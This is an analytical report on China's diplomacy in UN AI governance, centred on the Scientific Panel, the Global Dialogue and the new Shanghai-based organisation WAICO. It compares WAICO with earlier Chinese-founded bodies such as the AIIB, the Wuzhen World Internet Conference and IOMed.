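Some experts in China would like the United Nations to take on testing of dangerous AI. In November 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's cyberspace regulator organises, published a report on AI safety with contributions from about 40 Chinese and foreign experts. The report observed that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border testing of frontier models, and proposed a UN-centred arrangement with shared tests, early warning and procedures for halting a model's deployment. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, found little sign that political leaders shared this interest, since the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

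Chinese officials want the UN at the centre of AI governance, but mostly as a place to discuss access and development. China has sponsored a resolution in the General Assembly, organised a group of supportive governments and backed both of the UN's new AI bodies. Then it founded WAICO outside the UN. WAICO's founding agreement includes friendly language about the UN but apparently no duty to report to it. WAICO has not started work, so it is too early to know whether it will contribute to the UN's discussions or compete with them.

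### A resolution and a group of friends

The General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024, both by consensus. The United States led the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led the second, resolution 78/311, in July. It urges the UN system to strengthen cooperation on capacity building, especially for developing countries, according to *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程*, a study of the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance by two Fudan University scholars (Jiang and Jiang, 2026). The resolution does not oblige any government to provide money or training.

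In September 2024 China followed up with its own capacity-building plan and held a training workshop in Shanghai with the UN. Two more workshops followed. China and Zambia also set up the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. A group of friends is an informal circle of governments that support a cause at the UN, with no vote or legal powers of its own. Basu counts eighty countries and UN entities in this one and describes its work as events and seminars.

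Jiang and Jiang place the group's founding after the 2024 resolution, and the government announcement they cite dates from December, so Basu cannot be quite right that the group tabled the resolution. China seems to have won the resolution first and then organised its supporters into a more lasting group.

The group is the closest thing China has to a forum of its own inside the UN. Governments can join without ratifying a treaty or paying yearly contributions. Zambia later signed WAICO's agreement, but dozens of other governments in the group probably have not, since the agreement has only 38 signatories.

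### The talks on resolution 79/325

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but left the details for later. They then negotiated these in New York for several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the UN library's record for *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

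The Panel's 40 experts write a yearly report summarising existing research, and governments, companies and others meet in the Dialogue to discuss policy. Neither body can make rules. Their work covers only civilian AI, a limit that negotiators had already written into a July draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025).

China's part in these talks is hard to isolate because it acted with the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. Iraq spoke for "the Group of 77 and China" when the Assembly adopted the resolution, and called the negotiations "complex and evolving" (Group of 77, 2025). According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its main demands, which were capacity building and a real part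 for developing countries in AI governance. Iraq also stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency.

The European Union had different aims, a scientifically independent Panel and a Dialogue open to more than governments, but it also welcomed the outcome. Neither statement mentions anything that only China had asked for. China had publicly backed an early start for both bodies in its 2025 Action Plan, but the resolution looks like a bargain between developing countries and Europe that China supported, and there is little reason to call it a Chinese design.

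### How the United States voted

The American position hardened in stages.

| Date | At the UN | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | First resolution on AI | Led it | Joined the consensus |
| July 2024 | Resolution on capacity building | Joined the consensus | Led it |
| August 2025 | Resolution setting up the Panel and the Dialogue | Let it pass without a vote | Joined the consensus |
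| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| July 2026 | First session of the Dialogue | Sent a senior adviser | Sent a minister |

The United States could easily have demanded a vote on the AI bodies in August 2025, but it did not. At the same meeting it demanded one on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against. A month later, though, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI, as Jiang and Jiang recount.

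The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, and this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The other 72 member states did not vote.

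WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with Russia and China, so the vote was not a Chinese victory over the West. China needed only to vote with the majority to look more supportive of the UN than the United States. Its representative used the occasion to ask the Panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue".

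### The first Global Dialogue

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations, which included more than 60 ministers, and over 1,000 organisations took part. The EU's representative called it the first meeting of all UN members devoted to AI governance (European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)).

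Li Lecheng, then China's industry minister, led its delegation. He offered help to other countries, especially in the Global South, according to *China's Vision Shines in Global AI Governance* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Ambassador Jia Guide, speaking in the session on the gap between countries with and without AI, wanted to keep the UN as the main channel and concentrate on capacity building, according to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides".

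That definition is aimed at the United States, which was asking other countries to join its "AI alliance". It also suits China, the main alternative supplier. Jia promoted the 2023 Initiative and invited everyone to the World AI Conference, but the ministry's summary does not mention WAICO, whose agreement 29 countries signed ten days later.

The United States had voted against the Panel but attended the meeting where the Panel presented its first report. The American speaker, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

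More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the session. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most of the others put safety first. China's favourite subject is therefore also the governments' top priority, and China did not need to push them into it. The ranking also suggests that a forum where governments have the main say will tend to spend less time on dangerous models than scientists would like.

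### An organisation outside the UN system

In the 2023 Initiative, China supported discussions within the UN framework about an international institution for AI. The UN's discussions produced the Panel and the Dialogue, but WAICO came from a proposal China made in Shanghai.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an "independent" intergovernmental organisation that "follows the purposes of the UN Charter". The reference to the Charter adds little, because WAICO's signatories already belong to the UN and have accepted the Charter. A clause in Article 3 of the founding agreement matters more, because it makes promoting "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework", in the wording Magliveras gives, one of WAICO's functions.

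But convergence could mean that WAICO takes a text the General Assembly has adopted and helps its members apply it, or that WAICO's members agree on a text in Shanghai and then try to get the Assembly to adopt it. The clause allows both, and as Magliveras describes it, it does not oblige WAICO to report to the UN or follow its decisions.

An outside organisation normally gets a legal link to the UN in one of two ways. The General Assembly can grant it observer status, which lets it attend meetings and speak but not vote. IRENA, the renewable energy agency, became an observer in 2011, the year after its founding treaty entered into force. An organisation can also form a closer link by signing a relationship agreement, which is a treaty with the UN. The IAEA has one and reports to the General Assembly every year.

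Neither Magliveras nor the ministry mentions any such link for WAICO. This proves little for now, because the agreement is not yet in force and WAICO has no Council that could apply to the UN. Article 3 also lists cooperation with other international organisations among WAICO's functions, so it could apply later. If WAICO still had not sought observer status after two or three years of operation, that would be better evidence that its founders wanted to keep their distance from the UN.

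China's desire for control is a better explanation than American opposition for why it founded WAICO itself instead of asking the General Assembly to create it. The United States has no veto in the Assembly and found only one ally there in February 2026. But European governments would have pressed for human rights language and a place for civil society, other cities could have bid for the headquarters, and the organisation would probably have had UN staff and UN budget rules. By founding WAICO itself, China obtained the headquarters and wrote the first draft. It may also have wanted to move faster, because the UN took nearly a year to agree the details of two bodies that have no powers.

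### What Guterres endorsed

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing on 16 July. The next day, Foreign Minister Wang Yi welcomed him as a witness to the signing, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). Guterres brought senior colleagues, including the head of the UN Development Programme (UNDP, 2026).

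Guterres then spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference, in a speech the UN published as *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (Guterres, 2026). He called the 2023 Initiative a strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership, and WAICO "its natural development". Calling WAICO a natural development was generous, given that the Initiative had proposed discussions at the UN. He linked WAICO to an earlier Chinese project but did not present it as part of the UN system.

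A few lines later, Guterres said that every nation needed a seat at the table, and that "the table has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance". He had used the same image for the Dialogue in Geneva eleven days earlier (ITU, 2026). Xinhua's report on the launch, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (Xinhua, 2026), quotes "natural development" and the line about every nation's seat, but not the sentence about the Dialogue that follows, so a reader could easily conclude that the table was WAICO.

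Guterres had reasons to be polite, because he was asking for support for a UN-supported network for capacity building and for a Global Fund for AI that he was about to propose, and both need willing governments. He said he was encouraged that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres to the network. He also said things a Chinese host might not have chosen, including that "human rights must be protected". Other UN officials in Shanghai called for multilateral rules at a separate forum, according to Caixin's *U.N. Officials Urge Multilateral AI Rules to Avert Economic Divide* (2026).

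The Secretary-General's presence gave WAICO a respectability that few new organisations have at their launch. It did not create a legal tie to the United Nations, because only the member states can grant one.

On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. This goes well beyond what the Panel or the Dialogue can do. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Such oversight would also test China, which has been more willing to join UN discussions than to let outsiders examine its models.

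### Is WAICO a supplement to the UN?

Chinese officials present WAICO as part of their support for multilateral cooperation. In June 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN called it a major step "to practice multilateralism" and a response to the call of the Global South. Officials also continue to describe the UN as the main channel for global AI governance, as Ambassador Li Song did even at an energy conference in Vienna (Xinhua's *China supports UN as main channel for global AI governance* (2026)).

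Jiang and Jiang use "main channel" to mean that the UN connects different institutions, aligns their norms and gets them to cooperate with it, not that it has an exclusive right to lead. On that definition, an organisation in Shanghai is no more of a problem for the UN's role than the OECD in Paris.

If WAICO is a supplement, we would expect China to keep investing in the UN, and WAICO to apply UN texts or do practical work the UN cannot afford. China is still investing in the UN. It sent a minister to Geneva, nominated a centre to Guterres's network and co-hosts training with the UN. There is some evidence for the second expectation too, though it comes from Chinese ministries and not yet from WAICO. The ethics plan that Xinhua reported from Shanghai in July was drafted within the framework of the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement to which the Global Digital Compact is attached.

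However, China's effort is uneven. Xi opened the conference in Shanghai, while an industry minister went to Geneva. Some of WAICO's planned work will also duplicate the UN's, since both want to connect developing countries with training and technology.

Jiang and Jiang worry that the EU, the OECD and small groups of like-minded states compete with the UN for governments' attention and could lead some members to neglect its AI work. Their article appeared online in May 2026, ten months after China proposed WAICO, but does not discuss it. Their argument still counts against the official account. If the OECD's work can distract governments from the UN, so can a new organisation with its own council, budget and yearly meeting.

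### Is it a caucus?

Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree positions among its members and then bring them to the UN. He thinks China already does something similar through informal bodies such as the Group of Friends. He sees China's training and technology exports as the other half of the strategy, because they increase its material power while its UN diplomacy makes its state-centred approach look legitimate.

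The founding agreement allows for this, as Article 3 gives WAICO the function of helping to "build policy consensus". Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin told ministers in Shanghai that China wanted the organisation to become a platform for trust, "building consensus" and cooperation, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). But almost every international organisation tries to build consensus, so the phrase alone does not show what WAICO's members would do with that consensus.

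If WAICO worked as a caucus, its members would meet before UN sessions, issue joint statements, propose the same amendments and vote together on matters where other developing countries were divided. None of this could have happened yet, because the Council does not exist. The first good opportunity will be in May 2027, when the Dialogue meets in New York and governments review the Global Digital Compact.

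China's other coalitions have behaved somewhat as Basu predicts. In July 2025 the BRICS leaders issued a statement backing the UN system as the framework for AI governance, and that September the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation endorsed a central UN role. Jiang and Jiang cite both as Chinese support for the UN as the main channel. In both cases China was also gathering agreement outside the UN on what should happen inside it. The two descriptions are compatible, and it is normal for groups at the UN, including the EU, to caucus before a vote.

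What WAICO would add is less clear, because China can already reach developing countries through the Group of 77, BRICS and the Group of Friends without a treaty. Iran took a position close to China's without WAICO's help. It argued in the February debate that the voice of developing countries must be heard, months before it signed WAICO's agreement in July.

The members would also be hard to hold to a common position. Georgia signed WAICO's agreement in July, but in February the EU had welcomed the Panel on Georgia's behalf as well as its own. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, in June and signed WAICO's agreement three weeks later. Kazakhstan's president told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution for the future of AI. Governments like these will probably take what is useful from each side and decide their UN votes case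 by case.

Basu acknowledges that a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on cyberspace did not win over developing countries as a whole. A weak form of his prediction is plausible, in which China uses WAICO as one more place to test wording and look for co-sponsors. WAICO is much less likely to become a disciplined bloc of 38.

### Does it fill a space the UN left empty?

Magliveras thinks the UN has done little of substance to regulate AI. He writes that UN resolutions, the Compact and the two new bodies cannot produce binding law, and that nobody is discussing a treaty. He believes the UN Charter gave the UN this job, and that with the organisation "in tatters" it is "no wonder" newcomers will try to usurp it.

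He is right about binding law, but the UN is active on AI. Jiang and Jiang cite a 2025 report that counted 729 AI projects across 53 UN entities, 79% more projects than the year before. They see a different weakness in the UN, where many offices have overlapping duties and no single department coordinates them. They also concede that deciding by consensus keeps the Assembly away from sensitive subjects.

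WAICO does not seem to be writing the rules that the UN has failed to write. So far its signatories have talked about training and technology, rather than taking their regulatory disputes to Shanghai. WAICO also lacks the power to impose rules, so it would do little about the lack of binding law. It could do more about practical needs, by matching members with suppliers.

Magliveras suggests a larger role for WAICO. If it developed rules, he suggests, the UN could hardly keep it out of the Dialogue, and if the Scientific Panel had to draft a legal instrument, WAICO's work would have to be one of the cornerstones. The first suggestion is reasonable, because the Dialogue already admits many kinds of organisations. In the second, he misjudges the Panel's job, which is to summarise research. Its co-chairs would not even recommend policies in their first report.

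Global AI governance also has gaps partly because powerful countries prefer it that way. The United States opposes global governance of AI on principle, and China has not proposed a binding treaty either. A new organisation in Shanghai does not change either government's position.

### Why the General Assembly suits China

China is always entitled to a seat in the General Assembly, but its place at each AI summit has depended on the host's decision. At Bletchley, it was absent on the second day because the host had chosen a smaller group.

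The voting numbers in the UN General Assembly also favour China. The Group of 77 countries make up more than two-thirds of the UN's 193 members, enough to pass any resolution if they vote together, and many of them want what China offers. Zambia's vote in the Assembly counts as much as America's, whereas a summit host can give the United States, Britain or a large AI company more time than Zambia.

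China also risks little in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding, and a text that needs the support of almost every country is unlikely to include the shared risk thresholds that ministers took up at Seoul, which China declined to endorse. China can cite a large majority against American export controls without having to open its own models to inspection.

American policy has made the UN even more attractive to China, because Chinese diplomats will meet less organised opposition there. Basu describes cuts to the State Department's cyber diplomacy and the American withdrawal at the start of 2026 from several groups, including the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet.

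China does not automatically get what it wants at the UN, though. The Dialogue admitted more than a thousand organisations from outside government and devoted one of its four thematic sessions to human rights and oversight. China also has only one vote there, so it must persuade developing countries again on each issue, including those that divide them, such as human rights safeguards.

### Why developing countries might prefer the UN to Shanghai

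A government already has a say in AI rules at the UN without ratifying a new treaty, paying a separate contribution or explaining to the United States why it has joined a Chinese organisation. Basu sees the Dialogue as a place where developing countries can shape norms without choosing between the United States and China. Small countries can even run the meeting, as El Salvador and Estonia did in Geneva, whereas in Shanghai China is the host, the largest economy and probably the main supplier.

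Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised after the summer's meetings drew a similar contrast. Several saw the Dialogue as a real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while the speakers on China described WAICO as more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments. The discussion took place at an American think tank and the speakers were anonymous, so it is weak evidence of what developing countries think. Attendance is better evidence. Delegations from 163 countries went to Geneva, more than four times the number of countries that have signed WAICO's agreement, though attending a two-day meeting is a much smaller step than joining an organisation.

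The UN has less to offer governments than China does. Guterres's Global Fund was still a proposal when he spoke in July, whereas Xi offered 5,000 training places the same morning. A ministry that needs engineers more than influence may get more from Shanghai, though it can use both. The current mandate of the UN's Dialogue covers only one more session, in New York, and the General Assembly will have to renew it if governments want to keep taking part.

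## How did China's earlier parallel institutions turn out?

WAICO's training and technology are still mostly promises, but China has set up other international bodies alongside older ones, and two have been running for a decade or more. One, a development bank that the United States opposed, now lends jointly with the World Bank but has also drawn some business away from it. The other, an internet conference, has had little visible effect on how the internet is governed. A mediation organisation and a data organisation are too new to judge.

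| Institution | Start | Members at launch | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), Beijing | Opened 16 January 2016 | 57 founding members | 111 members |
| World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | First summit in 2014; an organisation since 12 July 2022 | Companies, institutions and individuals from nearly 20 countries | 190 members from about 40 countries |
| International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), Hong Kong | Signed 30 May 2025; in force 29 August 2025 | 33 signatory states | 48 signatory or acceding states, of which 19 are parties |
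| World Data Organization, Beijing | 30 March 2026 | Over 200 companies, universities and other bodies from more than 40 countries | Founded this year |

### The bank that was supposed to be a rival

When Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, developing countries had long complained about the World Bank, the leading international development lender, whose largest shareholder is the United States. They found its approvals slow and its conditions intrusive, and it did not lend enough for infrastructure.

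The Obama administration lobbied its allies not to join the new bank and warned that it would dilute environmental, social and governance standards, according to IGCC, a University of California research institute. China reduced its voting share but kept a veto. It also promised to follow international standards and hired veterans of the older development banks to help write its safeguards. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Italy joined anyway, and the United States and Japan are now the only G7 countries outside it.

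The AIIB agreed to finance projects with the World Bank three months after it opened. TXF's *World Bank and AIIB unite on projects* (2016) described the two as "once seen as potential rivals" and reported that they were considering about a dozen joint projects. By January 2026 they had co-financed 56 projects, totalling $13.6 billion according to AIIB (2026). These 56 made up about 15% of the more than 360 projects the AIIB had approved. With those shared with the Asian Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development included, joint projects made up more than a third of the total.

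Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2025) write in *Strategic Evaluations* that the AIIB's founders still appear to have turned away from some World Bank projects to work with the new bank. The estimated fall in new World Bank infrastructure projects among the AIIB's developing-country founders averaged 22% between 2016 and 2019, though it had weakened by 2019. The fall also appeared among founders that had not yet received an AIIB project, so the new bank's loans cannot have been the whole cause. Having an alternative may have been enough to make these governments less willing to put up with the World Bank's procedures.

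The AIIB therefore both cooperated and competed with the World Bank. If WAICO has a similar effect, its members might keep attending the AI summits but put less work into them, which attendance lists would not show.

### Twelve years of Wuzhen

China started the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province, in 2014. In his 2015 speech there, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi complained that the existing rules for cyberspace "hardly reflect the desires and interests of the majority of countries". Several older bodies already dealt with internet governance. ICANN coordinates internet addresses, the Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, and the UN's Internet Governance Forum has convened governments, companies and civil society every year since 2006. CircleID (2015) called Wuzhen a "unilateral event" for which the Chinese government picked the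 non-governmental guests, in contrast to the UN forum, where all groups took part on an equal footing.

The World Internet Conference began badly. DigiChina's *China’s World Internet Conference Struggles to Live Up to Its Name* (2018) recounts that in 2014 Chinese officials slipped a draft "Wuzhen Declaration" under guests' hotel doors around midnight and asked for any changes by 8 a.m. Few guests signed it. In later years the United States sent junior embassy staff and the European Commission mid-level officials to take notes. Companies were keener, and the heads of Apple, Google and Cisco came in 2017. But supporters of the existing system of internet governance hardly debated with supporters of a state-led one.

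In 2022 China turned the World Internet Conference into a membership organisation whose founding members included companies and individuals as well as institutions, as Li reported in *China's World Internet Conference goes 'international'*. Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, wrote in Brookings' *Protecting the open internet from China's latest governance body* that Beijing hoped the new organisation would displace the older bodies. He thought this unlikely in the short term, partly because China still depended on those bodies to advance its agenda.

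The Wuzhen conference still mainly produces voluntary texts, awards and an exhibition. About 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions attended in November 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026), but ministerial-level officials came from fewer than 20 countries. The guests discussed AI, and the organisers issued an initiative on open AI with 18 proposals. This overlapped with the World AI Conference's work in Shanghai four months earlier, so China's forums duplicate each other as well as foreign ones.

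American companies still take part, and IBM and the chipmaker AMD received awards in 2026. In March the organisation's AI committee discussed a planned yearly report on frontier AI safety with specialists from bodies including the OECD and UNESCO, according to the World Internet Conference, and a Cambridge researcher helps lead the programme. So Wuzhen has become a useful meeting place for companies and some experts, but governments do not settle the internet's rules there.

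### Mediation in Hong Kong

IOMed mediates disputes between states, between a state and a foreign investor, and between companies. A mediator helps the two sides reach their own agreement, whereas a judge or arbitrator decides for them. When governments signed IOMed's founding convention in May 2025, Foreign Minister Wang Yi argued that the UN Charter recommends mediation but that no intergovernmental legal organisation provided it. IOMed would fill this "institutional gap", according to his speech on the Chinese foreign ministry's website.

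Eight states had ratified IOMed's convention when the organization opened that October, and its *Basic Documents* now lists 19 parties. No G7 or EU member has signed the convention, and India and Singapore have not joined.

IOMed's cases have been modest so far. Its secretary-general, Teresa Cheng, told Xinhua for *IOMed eyes inclusive global mediation ecosystem* (2026) that it had handled several, but the one she described was a dispute between a Chinese company and a Singaporean one over a chain of ship-hire contracts. They settled after one day of mediation in May 2026. This service is useful, but other mediators and arbitrators also handle shipping disputes. A dispute between two governments would better test whether IOMed can fill the gap Wang described.

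Venezuela, Myanmar and Cuba exclude sovereignty disputes from IOMed. China will not submit its World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes, so it has chosen not to make IOMed compete with the WTO on trade. Brookings' *The purpose and promise of China’s International Organization for Mediation* (2025) predicts that IOMed will be a serious competitor to existing dispute settlement bodies if it proves effective. For now it coexists with them. The secretary of the UN's trade law commission and a judge of the International Court of Justice are due to speak at IOMed's first forum on 8 December, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Inaugural IOMed Forum to Take Place Next Tuesday Draws Over 600 Registrations* (2026).

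A UN representative also attended the signing and "warmly" congratulated the founders on the Secretary-General's behalf, according to the UN's *Remarks at Signing Ceremony of the Convention*. António Guterres's kind words about WAICO a year later were therefore not unusual for a new Chinese organisation.

### A "WTO for data" without states

The World Data Organization's founders wanted to narrow the "data divide", the gap between countries that can collect and use data and those that cannot. They presented it as the first professional international body for the subject and did not point to an older organisation that had failed. SESEC's *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as “WTO for Data”* (2026) repeats a comparison that overstates its authority. The WTO's members are governments that have accepted binding rules, while the data organisation is non-governmental. CGTN (2026) lists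 companies, universities, think tanks, international organisations and financial institutions among its members.

The World Data Organization's members adopted a charter and elected a council at its first meeting. The chair of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development spoke at the meeting, so the organisation began on good terms with at least one older body. *China inaugurates World Data Organization in Beijing* (Cheng, 2026) reports that it aims to become an influential centre for data governance by about 2030, but eight months after the launch, it is hard to judge whether it will.

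### What separated the cases, and where WAICO fits

| | Did Western governments join? | What does it offer? | Does an older body do the same job? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIB | Many, but not the United States | Loans, from a bank with $100 billion in capital | Yes, the World Bank | Mostly cooperation, with some competition |
| World Internet Conference | No, though Western companies take part | Discussion and voluntary texts | Yes, several | Little effect on internet rules |
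| IOMed | No | Mediation | Partly, through courts, arbitrators and other mediators | Too early to judge |
| World Data Organization | Governments are not its members | Data projects and dialogue | Partly | Too early to judge |
| WAICO | No | Training, a matching platform for suppliers, shared standards | Partly, at the UN and the summits | Not yet in operation |

The AIIB did nearly the same job as the World Bank, yet it has cooperated with an older body more than China's other parallel institutions have. This is partly because the AIIB estimates that Asia alone needs $3 trillion of infrastructure investment a year, far more than any one bank can lend, so two banks can share a project and both benefit. It is harder to compromise over rules, as when one government wants states to run the internet and another wants companies and engineers to keep their say.

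WAICO plans to do both kinds of work. Developing countries need much more training in AI than anyone provides, so in that area WAICO could work with the UN as the AIIB does with the World Bank. Its work on shared rules and standards could meet the same resistance that Wuzhen did.

WAICO does not have the AIIB's money, and the training places Xi offered in July come from China rather than WAICO. European governments had a reason to join a bank with $100 billion in capital, even against American wishes, because members have a say in how it lends. So far, WAICO offers them few comparable decisions to influence.

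WAICO's membership looks most like IOMed's. Of WAICO's 37 identified signatories, 25 have also signed IOMed's mediation convention, compared with about nine expected by chance. WAICO has also attracted several larger countries that IOMed has not, including Brazil, Russia, South Africa and Vietnam. But IOMed's convention took effect three months after it was signed, while four months after WAICO's agreement was signed, only China and Russia were known to have approved it.

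China also compromised more over the AIIB than at the Wuzhen conference. It gave up some of its votes in the bank and let outsiders shape the bank's safeguards, but at Wuzhen it gave its guests one night to accept a text. China already has less formal power in WAICO, where it has no veto, than in the AIIB. No G7 country has signed even so, so further concessions would probably have to concern something else, such as who runs the Secretariat or who checks its standards.

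### Is China's record as weak as Schaefer thinks?

Kendra Schaefer wrote for DigiChina that China's efforts to establish technology governance organisations "haven't historically been particularly successful". She gave no examples, but Wuzhen is a good one if success means changing how governments make rules, and less so if it means attracting participants, since the conference has lasted 12 years and draws guests from most of the world.

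Wuzhen is also the only good test of her claim among the four, because the World Data Organization was less than four months old when she wrote, and neither the AIIB nor IOMed governs technology. The AIIB shows that China can found a large and lasting institution, so a general inability to build organisations would not explain why its technology bodies are weak, if they are. A more likely explanation is that governments care more about who writes rules for their networks than about who lends them money for a road. The bank's history supports Schaefer's more hopeful view of WAICO's offer, provided the training and technology arrive.

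Two cases with long records, one successful and one disappointing, are too few to show which of their many differences mattered. A bank's results are also much easier to count than those of a body that tries to spread norms. Such a body might train an official who drafts a law ten years later, and nobody would trace the law back to the training. Wuzhen may therefore have had more influence than its public record suggests.

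Early forecasts about the AIIB also give reason for caution in predicting how WAICO will turn out. Western officials expected the bank to undercut the World Bank with lower standards, but it largely aligned its lending standards with those of the older banks. The warnings may have helped prevent the outcome they predicted, since China made concessions partly in response to them. WAICO's Council has not yet written its rules of procedure, so foreign criticism could still change WAICO too.
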